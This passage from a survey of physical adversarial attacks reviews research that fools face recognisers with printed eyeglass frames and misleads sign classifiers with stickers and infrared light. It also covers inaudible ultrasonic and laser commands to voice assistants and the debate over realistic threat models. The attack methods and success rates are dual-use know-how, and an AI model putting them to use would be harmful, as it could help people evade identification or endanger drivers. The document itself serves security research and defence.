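A year earlier, Sharif and colleagues had used a simpler version of this averaging. They searched for one pattern that worked on a set of photographs of the same person, and shifted and rotated it slightly at random during the search. They also added two penalties to the quantity the search minimises.

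The first is total variation, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = sum over i, j of √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Here r is the perturbation and rᵢ,ⱼ is its value at row i, column j. A patch of uniform colour scores 0, while a checkerboard of zeros and ones scores about 1.4 per pixel. The penalty favours gradual changes of colour, which cameras capture more faithfully. These patterns also look more natural, which makes it easier for the wearer to plausibly deny an attack.

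The second penalty is the non-printability score. The researchers printed a palette of colours, photographed it, and reduced the result to a list P of 30 colours that the printer could produce. The score of a pixel with colour c is the product of its distances from all the colours in the list:

NPS(c) = product over p in P of abs(c − p)

If the colour is in the list, one factor is zero, so the whole product is zero. With only two printable greys, 0.2 and 0.7, a pixel of 0.7 scores 0, and a pixel of 0.95 scores 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The full problem for someone who wants to pass as person c* is then

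minimise over r: [ sum over photos x of loss(f(x + r), c*) ] + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where f(x + r) is the network's output for the altered photo and the constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of each penalty. Athalye and colleagues dealt with colour differently. The colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next, so a fixed list would have been unreliable. They included random colour errors in T and looked for a pattern that worked despite them.

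### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues confined their perturbation to the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face picture, but set no limit on how much the colours there could change. They printed the front on glossy paper for about 22 cents and attached it to real frames. They attacked two face recognition networks, one that could recognise 10 people and another that could recognise 143. They had built both on a published network with 98.95% accuracy on a standard test.

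Three of the researchers wore the glasses while standing at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each tried "dodging" (not being recognised as oneself) and impersonating a randomly chosen person. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence exceeded a threshold that an operator might set to keep strangers out.

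| Wearer | People the network knew | Dodging | Impersonated person | Success | Success above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| Woman, 24 | 10 | 97% | Man, 24 (a colleague) | 88% | 75% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
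| Man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was much more reliable than impersonation, which fits the general rule that untargeted attacks are easier. Impersonation worked either well or hardly at all, depending on the pair of people. The 24-year-old man at first could not dodge the smaller network at all. He was the only person who wore glasses in its training pictures, so the researchers suspected that the network associated glasses with him. To dodge it, he needed larger, more conspicuous frames that covered 10% of the picture.

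Sharif and colleagues also tested the attack digitally, on photographs of celebrities. Frames drawn onto a picture of Reese Witherspoon made the network label it Russell Crowe. Dodging with digital frames always worked. Impersonation worked in about 92% of attempts against a network trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities and in all attempts against the two smaller networks. They then tested digital frames against Face++, a commercial service that returned only its top three matches with scores. All four impersonation attempts succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each. They didn't wear the frames for this test, so it does not show that a person could have fooled the service through a camera.

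The 2016 frames had garish patterns, and the researchers left the question of whether people would notice them to later work. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues took up that question in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018). They could not write a formula for "looks like ordinary glasses", so they trained one network to design frames and another to tell its designs from real ones, using 16,680 pictures made from real designs. The first network's frames had to fool both the second network and the face recogniser. In one digital example, adding the frames to a photo of the actor Owen Wilson cut the probability the recogniser assigned to his identity from 1.00 to below 0.01.

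The same three people wore the new glasses against four networks, moving their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle. On average, the networks failed to identify the wearer in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for glasses made by the 2016 method. Impersonation succeeded in about 70% of video frames, compared with 31%. The impersonation figures are somewhat inflated because when an attempt failed, the researchers tried another randomly chosen target, in one case going as far as a fourth.

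Tilting or turning the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of success against two of the networks. Dodging still worked 96% of the time in light ranging from about that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, but only because the researchers had modelled how light changes the printed colours. For one wearer, leaving out that model cut the average success rate from 88% to 40%.

In a user study, 301 participants looked at pictures of eyeglass frames and judged whether each design was real or made by an algorithm. They rated as real 61% of the real designs, 47% of the new attack designs and about a third of those made by the 2016 method. The study tested whether a pattern looks designed by a person, so it doesn't establish whether a guard would notice the glasses on someone's face.

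### A turtle and a baseball

The glasses only had to work from roughly in front. Athalye and colleagues wanted an object that would fool the Inception v3 classifier from any side. They first tested their method in simulation on ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi. For each one, they picked 20 wrong labels at random as targets. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of random views.

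For real objects, "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" added printer and camera errors to the simulation. The object could face any direction, the light could halve or double, and each colour channel could drift by up to 30%, but the camera's distance varied by only a fifth. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in full colour, walked around them, and took 100 photographs of each.

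| Object | Chosen wrong label | Got the chosen label | Got another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it did not give an altered print the chosen label, it often gave a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The pattern therefore seems to have shifted the classifier's representation of each object towards guns or coffee in general, rather than towards a single category.

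Comiter labels the turtle imperceivable, but the researchers write that while many of their examples are impossible to tell from the originals, others have noticeable changes. They require only that a person can still clearly identify the object. Making the attacks robust in three dimensions also took much larger changes. Flat pictures that had to survive only modest rotation, scaling, noise and lighting needed an average change per pixel about a hundredth of that for the simulated 3D objects. The researchers expected that a more accurate printer would have allowed a fainter pattern on the turtle.

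### A patch that works in any scene

All these attacks changed one particular object or person. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that an attacker could put next to any object. They adapted expectation over transformation so that the average runs over pictures and positions as well as distortions:

maximise over p: E [ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A(p, x, l, t) is picture x after the attacker distorts patch p by t and pastes it at location l. Averaging over x makes the patch universal, like the perturbations in the previous section, so the attacker does not need to know what else will be in the scene. The patch has no budget ε because it completely replaces the pixels beneath it.

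The best-known demonstration in "Adversarial Patch" (2017) used the classifier VGG16, which labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch added to the table and the banana still in full view, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way developers train classifiers. Each training photograph has only one correct label, though it may show several things, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. In digital tests, it worked much better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues expected a patch to have less effect on a system that labels each object separately, which should report a toaster where the patch is and label the rest of the scene as usual.

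The patch is plainly visible, although the researchers could disguise it as a tie-dye peace sign and keep much of its effect. It had to be bigger when they had no access to the target model. They trained it on four models and tested it on a fifth, and tried a printed patch on a phone app whose model they could not access. The app gave the wrong answer only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. They had not applied a printability penalty, which may explain some of the weakness. They measured success rates by pasting the patch into image files, 400 at each size, so the only evidence that it works through a camera comes from demonstrations.

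### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues combined the earlier ideas and tested them outdoors. Their method minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E [ loss(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*) ]

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else, so the perturbation δ stays on the sign. λ weights the penalty on the size of δ. The average is over pictures xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in each one. Some pictures were photographs from different distances and angles, and others were software variations. "Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" argued that simulated distortions alone can miss physical effects.

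To decide where to put the stickers, they first let the perturbation spread over the whole sign, with an ℓ1 penalty that drove most of the changes to zero. The remaining changes marked where the classifier was most sensitive, so they put the stickers there.

"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" (2018) tested its attacks on two classifiers built for the study. One recognised 17 common kinds of US sign and was 91% accurate. The other was 95.7% accurate on German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones. In the lab test, the researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 m away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the road test, they drove towards it at up to 32 km/h, filming with a phone starting about 76 m away, and classified every tenth frame.

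| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Wrong label | Lab | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, faint changes | US | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | US | Speed Limit 45 | 67% | – |
| Black and white blocks | US | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white blocks | German | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Each lab percentage is based on only 15 photographs, so "100%" means 15 out of 15. Some of the classifications were close. From 1.5 m away and 45 degrees to the side, for example, the US classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

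The results also depended on the researchers cropping the sign out of each picture by hand to match the pictures they had used to compute the stickers, which no one would do for a car. When they cropped less exactly, the rate for the chosen label fell to 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the German one, though the classifiers still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. A car also needs an object detector to find the sign in the scene first. The experiment did not include a detector, and neither classifier came from a car manufacturer.

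The same method worked on household objects. Inception v3 labeled a microwave with one sticker as a "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs, and a coffee mug with one sticker as a "cash machine" in 10 of 14.

### Later work on the same limits

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) found that physical attacks can be less conspicuous than these experiments suggested. It repeated the set-up of Kurakin and colleagues with six pictures, a newer phone and perturbation budgets between 2 and 16 of 255 steps. At first, printing destroyed the perturbations, and the classifier labelled the photographed pictures correctly. The study then used a straight-through estimator, which computes the loss from the classifier's output on the printed and photographed picture but passes the gradient back as if printing had changed nothing. This reduced accuracy to zero in many cases.

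So faint patterns can survive printing if the attacker corrects for a particular printer and camera. The correction is specific to that equipment, and the resulting pictures worked poorly as digital files. A sheet of paper that fills the frame is also much easier to use for an attack than a sign across the road, which covers fewer pixels in the image.

Work on road signs has instead kept the pattern large and moved it to where drivers don't look. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, note that most sign attacks cover the numbers or arrows that drivers read, and that a sticker may have to stay up unnoticed for a long time. They use image-segmentation software to find a sign's outline and train a network to fill a strip along its edge with a pattern that matches the sign's colour and texture. They report success rates of up to 90%, though the best case is a weak guide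 to typical performance. They also tested printed versions from several distances and angles. The design removes one reason why physical attacks had to be obvious, because a change can be big enough for a camera to register without covering anything a driver needs.

Viewpoint remains the hardest limit to measure. Fifteen photographs or one drive past a sign cover few of the positions from which a car might see it. *AdvScene* (2026) describes a way to test many more by building a 3D model of a real scene from ordinary photographs, attaching a fixed patch to an object in the scene, and running the target model on views from many distances and angles. The results show the range of conditions in which the patch works, which the study calls an "operational envelope". The method covers flat patches on rigid objects, but not 3D adversarial objects like the turtle or anything that bends, such as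 clothing.

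## Light, sound and infrared signals people cannot perceive (2017–2026)

A printed pattern usually has to be coarse to work when a camera captures it, and people can see coarse patterns. Researchers avoided this trade-off by using signals that sensors register but people cannot perceive. Microphones respond to ultrasound and light, and many cameras respond to infrared. An attacker has less reason to keep these signals weak because people cannot perceive them.

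### Ultrasonic voice commands

People hear sounds up to about 20 kHz, or 20,000 vibrations per second. Voice-controlled devices filter out anything higher, and earlier researchers had thought it impossible for them to pick up speech above that limit. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) got around the filter by exploiting a flaw in the microphone, which receives the sound before the filter does.

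An ideal microphone produces a signal proportional to the sound s that reaches it. A real one adds a small term proportional to the square:

output = A · s + B · s²

The attacker takes a spoken command m(t) and uses it to vary the loudness of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

If f is high enough, every part of this sound lies above 20 kHz and people hear nothing. But since cos²x = ½ + ½cos 2x, the squared term is

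s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

The first half expands to ½ + m + ½m², which contains the original command. The filter then removes everything near f and 2f, leaving the command with some distortion. For example, a 2 kHz tone on a 30 kHz carrier consists of sounds at 28, 30 and 32 kHz, and the microphone's output also contains the 2 kHz difference between neighbouring frequencies.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 16 types of device and seven speech recognition systems, and counted a command as successful only if the system got every word right. They made Siri start a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode, and manipulated an Audi's navigation system.

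The range depended heavily on the microphone. An iPhone 4s recognised commands from 175 cm away and an iPhone 6s from only 4 cm, though both ran Siri. An Amazon Echo managed 165 cm. Noise also reduced recognition. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in simulated office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise. In parallel work at Princeton, Song and Mittal reported in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) that their attack worked every time on an Android phone 3 m away and 80% of the time on an Echo 2 m away.

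Turning up an ultrasonic speaker to extend its range also produces an audible version of the hidden command at high power, because the speaker is slightly non-linear too, as Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Light Commands*. Other researchers reduced this problem by spreading the signal over an array of speakers. The survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports a range of up to 7.6 m for this method.

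### Laser commands

Sugawara and colleagues used light instead of sound. They aimed a laser at a microphone and varied the beam's brightness the way a sound wave varies in pressure. The microphone's output followed these changes at frequencies across the whole range of human hearing.

The microphones in phones and smart speakers contain a thin membrane that bends under sound pressure and a chip that turns the bending into a voltage. Light that reaches the chip creates a current, which the rest of the device processes as if it came from sound. When researchers covered the chip with opaque resin, this effect disappeared, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. They suspect the light makes the membrane vibrate.

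The researchers tested 17 voice-controlled devices. They counted a device as vulnerable at a given distance only if it recognised all the test commands three times in a row. A Google Home speaker and one version of the Echo Plus met this standard across a 110 m corridor, the longest available, with a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's. A beam twelve times as strong worked on every device, though two phones responded only within 5 m. Most of the smart speakers responded across a 50 m corridor.

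The success rate fell sharply beyond 20 m. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 m, 27 at 25 m and none at 27 m. Sugawara and colleagues also controlled a Google Home from a bell tower 75 m away, through a closed double-glazed window.

A laser is silent, but the long-range tests used visible light, so a person in the room could have noticed a bright spot on the device. The device may also light up or reply aloud when it accepts a command. An infrared laser also worked and left no visible spot, but the researchers tested it only at about 30 cm because an invisible beam can damage people's eyes. They expect it to work at the same distances as the visible laser but have not shown this.

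### Flickering light and a camera's rows

Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues used this in *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) to hide a pattern in a lamp's light. The lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, so an object beneath it looks normally lit. But each row of the picture captures a slightly different moment of the flicker, so the camera produces coloured stripes.

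Let f(t) be the lamp's brightness at time t, from 0 to 1. Row y starts its exposure at time t_y and continues for a time t_e, so it receives the average brightness over that period:

g(y) = (1 / t_e) · ∫ f(t) dt, from t_y to t_y + t_e

The final picture is

picture = picture without the lamp + g(y) · contribution of the lamp at full brightness

The attacker chooses f(t) separately for red, green and blue light. On the phone that Sayles and colleagues used, successive rows start about 10 microseconds apart, and each row averages the flicker over its exposure time. At an exposure of 1/2000 s, 50 rows start in that time. At 1/250 s, 400 rows do, so neighbouring rows receive almost the same light and the stripes blur together.

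To find a flicker that changes the label, the researchers used expectation over transformation, the averaging method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. Besides viewpoints and colour errors, they averaged over the moment the camera starts taking the picture, since this moves the stripes up or down. They did not limit the size of the perturbation because they considered the flicker invisible by design.

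Stripes give an attacker only coarse control over an image, and some wrong labels were much easier to get than others. In simulation, a coffee mug was labelled "perfume" 99% of the time, but a rifle was labelled "binoculars" only 35% of the time. Sayles and colleagues then tested a real mug with one phone camera and ResNet-101, a standard image classifier to which they had full access. The classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken at an exposure of 1/2000 s and in 72% of 194 taken at 1/750 s. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 s.

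Bright surroundings also weaken the attack, because the lamp then supplies a smaller share of the light. Sayles and colleagues therefore expect attackers to use it in dim or controlled indoor light, for example by taking over a smart bulb near a security camera. But cameras often lengthen their exposure in dim light, which blurs the stripes, so the attack also needs a camera that still takes short exposures.

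### Infrared light on road signs

Human vision ends at wavelengths of about 760 nanometres. Camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, up to about 1,000 nanometres, and record it as red, purple or magenta. Some cameras have a filter that blocks it, but *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) reports that many car cameras lack one, partly because infrared light helps them at night.

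Earlier infrared attacks on road signs could make a classifier err but could not reliably control which wrong label it gave. Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared light onto a sign through a transparent film printed with small squares. The squares block the light, so the camera records the sign's normal colours there and a reddish tint everywhere else, while people see an unchanged sign.

To plan the pattern on a computer, they modelled each colour channel c of the lit sign as

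new value in c = old value in c + ρ_c · old value in red

where ρ_c is largest for red and shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. They did not need the classifier's gradient. Their search starts with squares in random places, moves some of them, and keeps the new arrangement if the classifier's scores move towards the wanted mistake. In simulated dim light, it produced some wrong label for 95% of German signs, after an average of 68 queries.

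The outdoor tests used real signs lit at about 1,000 lux, roughly the light level of an overcast day. The first results column gives the share of ten patterns that worked with a stationary camera, and the other two give the share of video frames in which the attack worked as a car drove past.

| Attacker's goal | Stationary | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speed limit looks like a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
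| A speed limit looks like a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| A stop sign looks like a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign gets any wrong label | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| The system does not detect the sign | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The car started 30 m from the sign, and the stationary tests covered distances of 4 to 9 m. These are strong results for a physical attack, but full daylight can be more than ten times as bright as the test conditions. In the simulations, the success rate fell as the light increased. The researchers also used openly available models and cameras without infrared filters, so it is unclear from these tests how a carmaker's own system would respond.

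In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) made the pattern changeable by putting a spinning strip of infrared lights in front of a sign. Fast rotation turns a few lights into a full picture that only a camera can see. The attacker can switch the pattern on for one passing car and off for the next. The researchers report high success rates on 12 models at distances of up to 20 m.

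This attack has the opposite timing problem from the flickering lamp. The camera must expose each picture for at least one full rotation, or it captures only part of the pattern:

exposure time ≥ 1 / rotations per second

A display that turns 50 times a second needs a camera exposure of at least 1/50 s, which restricts the attack to dawn or night. People cannot see the infrared light, but someone standing close could notice the device on the sign, even though its spinning blades look nearly transparent.

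### Projections, shadows and fog

Other attacks also use light and weather, but in a form that people can see. Their success depends on nobody finding the change suspicious.

In 2021 Lovisotto and colleagues published SLAP, an attack that projects a visible pattern onto a road sign. Like the spinning display, it can change its pattern and appear only when needed, but Kühr and colleagues do not consider it stealthy. Zimmer and colleagues agree, because the projected light has to be bright. Some researchers have instead used visible light to project images too briefly for people to notice.

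Shadows are less conspicuous because they often fall on signs. A shadow can only darken part of a sign, so it gives an attacker fewer options than a colour projector does. Researchers have also imitated snow and weathering, but Zimmer and colleagues argue that such patterns often look unnatural enough to spot.

Fog can hide a much larger change. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, added simulated fog to satellite photographs. Their program generates smooth, irregular clouds, uses the classifier's gradient to adjust them, and blends them with the photograph:

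new picture = λ · fog + (1 − λ) · original

Here λ sets the fog's strength. If λ is 0.3, a pixel with an original value of 0.4 and a fog value of 0.9 gets a new value of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, a change of about 38 steps out of 255. Attacks that aim for invisible noise often limit each pixel's change to 8 steps. A viewer would easily notice a 38-step change, but might take it for weather.

The fog produced the attacker's chosen label for 97.67% of pictures in one collection and 99.93% in another. It also transferred to other networks at rates of up to 83.74%, and withstood JPEG compression better than pixel noise did. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the fog's broad, smooth shapes, which affect features that many networks share. However, they added the fog to image files with software, so this is a digital attack that imitates a physical event. An attacker would need access to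 the picture between the satellite and the classifier, and the experiments do not show that anyone could produce the right fog over a real place.

### Fixing the sensor or the model

When Zimmer and colleagues tried adversarial training against their infrared patterns, the attack's success rate fell only from 95% to 63%. Smoothing the pictures before classification gave similar results. Both methods act after the infrared light has mixed with the sign's colours in the picture. A filter in front of the sensor would block the light before it reaches the sensor. Zimmer and colleagues did not test a filter, but they accept that it would hide the perturbation from the classifier completely.

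They nevertheless consider filters impractical for cars, because carmakers would have to pay for one on every camera and the cameras would lose infrared light that helps with lane markings and night driving. They also tried covering signs with infrared-absorbing film, but this made the signs harder to recognise in ordinary light. Kühr and colleagues, by contrast, propose filters as a defence, alongside software that looks for the colour traces infrared light leaves on a sensor.

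The choice is easier for microphones, since a voice assistant has no use for ultrasound or light. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound. The iPhone 6 Plus already resisted well in their tests, waking only from 2 cm away and recognising none of the commands that followed. Against lasers, Sugawara and colleagues suggest a barrier that blocks light but lets sound bend around it. The barrier also has to block infrared and ultraviolet, or an attacker could switch to those wavelengths.

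The flickering-lamp attack depends on a camera's rolling shutter, which records the rows of a picture at different moments. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so a flicker would change the brightness or colour of the whole picture but could not draw stripes. Sayles and colleagues did not test this as a defence. Manufacturers favour rolling shutters because they offer high resolution at high speed and cost less.

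Retraining is even less suited to the voice attacks, because the speech recogniser correctly transcribes a command that the owner never gave. The device's error is to act on it, so a defence has to work at the microphone or check who is speaking. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, lists sensor spoofing separately from adversarial attacks.

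Checking the voice alone gave little protection. Zhang and colleagues set up Siri with one synthetic voice and found that 35 of 89 others could also wake it. Sugawara and colleagues found a synthetic voice that passed for the owner's on each of the four phones and tablets they tested. These devices checked only the wake phrase against the owner's voice, so the command itself could come from anyone. The researchers suggest that an assistant could ask a simple random question before acting, which would stop an attacker who cannot hear the device but would also annoy its owner.

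Software can look for traces of an attack instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell ultrasonic commands from ordinary recordings, and it classified all 14 test samples correctly. That is too few samples to predict how well it would work in daily use, particularly as all the samples contained the same two words. Software could also compare the signals from a device's microphones to detect a laser aimed at one of them, because sound reaches them all. A wide beam covering the whole device might defeat this check.

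To detect the attack on road signs, Zimmer and colleagues count the separate shapes in the picture, since their infrared squares add many edges. This check reduced the attack's success to about 2% with a stationary camera and 25% from a moving car. They chose a different threshold for each case using the same images on which they reported the results, so the check could perform worse on new roads. An attacker who knew about it could also look for patterns with fewer shapes.

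No filter can remove a visible projection, shadow or bank of fog without also removing the light the camera needs. Defenders have to rely on the model or on other evidence, such as a map that gives the road's speed limit. Zimmer and colleagues caution that maps are often missing or out of date, and that a car will probably still brake if it detects a 20 km/h sign where its map gives a limit of 80.

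## The dispute over whether an attack must be invisible (from 2018)

Ultrasound and infrared light help an attacker only if somebody nearby would otherwise notice the attack and step in. Research on altered pictures mostly assumed that somebody would. In its standard problem, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only up to a limit ε, which is meant to keep the change too small for people to see. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face such a limit. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers that proposed defences. Few of these papers mentioned a real system, and almost none discussed one at length.

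### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can choose their starting input and by what the finished input must still achieve.

| Kind of input | Starting point | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | A person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | It keeps its content, such as a particular person or event | Pirated boxing stream |
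| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | It looks or sounds real | Command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries some payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | None | Stolen smartphone |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the original. The match must stay watchable, but the pirate can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. Viewers tolerate these visible changes because they want the free stream. Someone who posts compromising pictures of another person to harass them faces a similar filter. The victim must stay recognisable, but the picture can look obviously edited.

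In the voice assistant case, a voicemail or television advertisement contains a command that makes a smart speaker unlock a security system or buy something. The sound should not make anyone in the room suspicious. This case assumes that someone is listening and that the speaker does not confirm the command aloud. If the speaker does confirm it, the attacker gains little by disguising the command.

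Another non-suspicious attacker belongs to a group whose faces are on a list of banned people. Cameras scan for those faces, and guards watch for odd behaviour but do not know everyone on the list. Any disguise works if it looks like an ordinary, uncovered face. It can look very different from the attacker's own face, because the guards have nothing to compare it with.

A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has even more freedom, because nobody is watching and the thief can hold anything in front of the camera.

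Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change to an input, and found no compelling example. They accept that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change work will use a more obvious one. Their search covered the products of 2018, before language models gave attackers a reason to hide text from the models' users.

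### Easier ways to cause the same mistake

Many defence papers gave the altered stop sign as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over defeats every classifier, from every angle and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. But knocking over a stop sign cannot make a car misclassify it as a speed limit of 45, and a road crew will probably replace a fallen sign sooner than one with a few stickers on it.

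Other common examples have similar problems. A driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people can review the photographs, and a clear spray that overexposes the plate would stop both the camera and the reviewers from reading it. A forger could alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who checks the picture of the cheque will reverse the transaction.

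In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a model errs on a share e of these inputs, this takes 1/e attempts on average. The best robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 in 2024 correctly classified about 94% of unaltered pictures, so the attack would take about 17 attempts on average. Ordinary classifiers get nearly all of these pictures right, so the defence makes this attack easier.

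Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point and set out his own view in the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find one, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error almost every time on most undefended models, even though the inputs it produces are a vanishingly small part of all possible inputs. Goodfellow proposed choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present:

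expected error = (1 − p) · error on ordinary inputs + p · error under attack

Here p is the share of inputs that come from an attacker. In his example, a robustly trained model beat an undefended one only if p was at least 7.1% and the attackers used the method tested. A spam filter may well face that many hostile inputs, but an app that sorts holiday photos probably does not.

The paper also tested a defence against small changes by making large ones. The defence was the best available for handwritten digits at the time and could withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel value. When the researchers altered only the background, leaving the digit and a margin around it untouched, the defended model got every picture wrong, though people could still read the digits. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six queries and without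 any knowledge of the model.

### The case for studying tiny changes

A benchmark needs a correct answer for every attacked input. If a change is too small to alter what a picture shows, the original label still applies, and software can grade thousands of attacked pictures without human review. For this reason, Goodfellow and his co-authors chose changes with a small norm in 2014, as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, it had not carried over by 2018, because the best defences trained directly against that size limit and failed against other kinds of change.

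Fixed rules did make progress measurable, whereas progress against a standard like "looks normal to a security guard" would be hard to measure. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from these variables. This helped them raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points, to 74%. The formulas also predict that accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use.

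Limiting attacks to small norms also makes proofs possible. For a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, the formula for the strongest attack within the budget also gives the limit on what any other attack can do. In the earlier example with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, a budget of 0.001 can move the score by at most about 1.5. If a picture's score is 3 away from the point where the label changes, no attack within that budget can change the label, including attacks not yet invented. The exact calculation is intractable for large neural networks, so certified defences compute a cautious bound instead. Proofs are valuable because tests can mislead. By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

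Finally, tiny changes reveal what a model relies on. If a change alters the model's label but nothing that a person would use to recognise the object, the model must be using other information. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that some image features help to predict the right label but break under slight changes. Adversarial training removes these features, which would explain why it often lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

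Gilmer and colleagues do not object to any of these reasons, but they criticize researchers for repeatedly presenting the work as protection for real systems. They recommend that authors either describe a realistic attacker or give a different motive.

### Why norms are a poor measure of visibility

Even if an attacker did need to hide, a norm would be a poor way to check whether they had succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a picture sideways by one pixel. People will hardly notice, but the change is large in any of the usual norms. Take a row of six pixels:

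before: 0 0 1 1 0 0
after: 0 0 0 1 1 0

Two values have changed by 1, the largest possible change, so the ℓ∞ norm is 1, about 32 times the common budget of 8/255. Any picture with a sharp edge between black and white gives the same result.

Pictures at the same distance from an original can also look very different from each other. One may be slightly brighter and another blurred or covered in blotches. Changing ε can't fix this, because at every distance people see some changes at once and take a long time to find others.

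Attacks that are equal under the norm can differ in how visible they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on models that take both pictures and text, all with a budget of 16 steps out of 255. Ten people each saw ten pictures from every attack and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 pictures were altered, so these figures rank the attacks by visibility but do not measure how likely someone is to notice one in daily life.

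### Measures closer to sight and hearing

Researchers have looked for better measures. A common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), given in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(1 / typical change per value)

where the typical change is the square root of the average squared change. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. It is really the ℓ2 norm on another scale, so it has the same weakness. Researchers do not agree on a cut-off either. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats changes as invisible above 40 decibels, a typical change of about 2.6 steps out of 255. *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* uses 30 decibels, or about 8 steps. The attack in the second study averaged 36.7 decibels, so it counts as invisible by one standard and not by the other. Researchers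 working on ballots later had a panel of experts set the limit.

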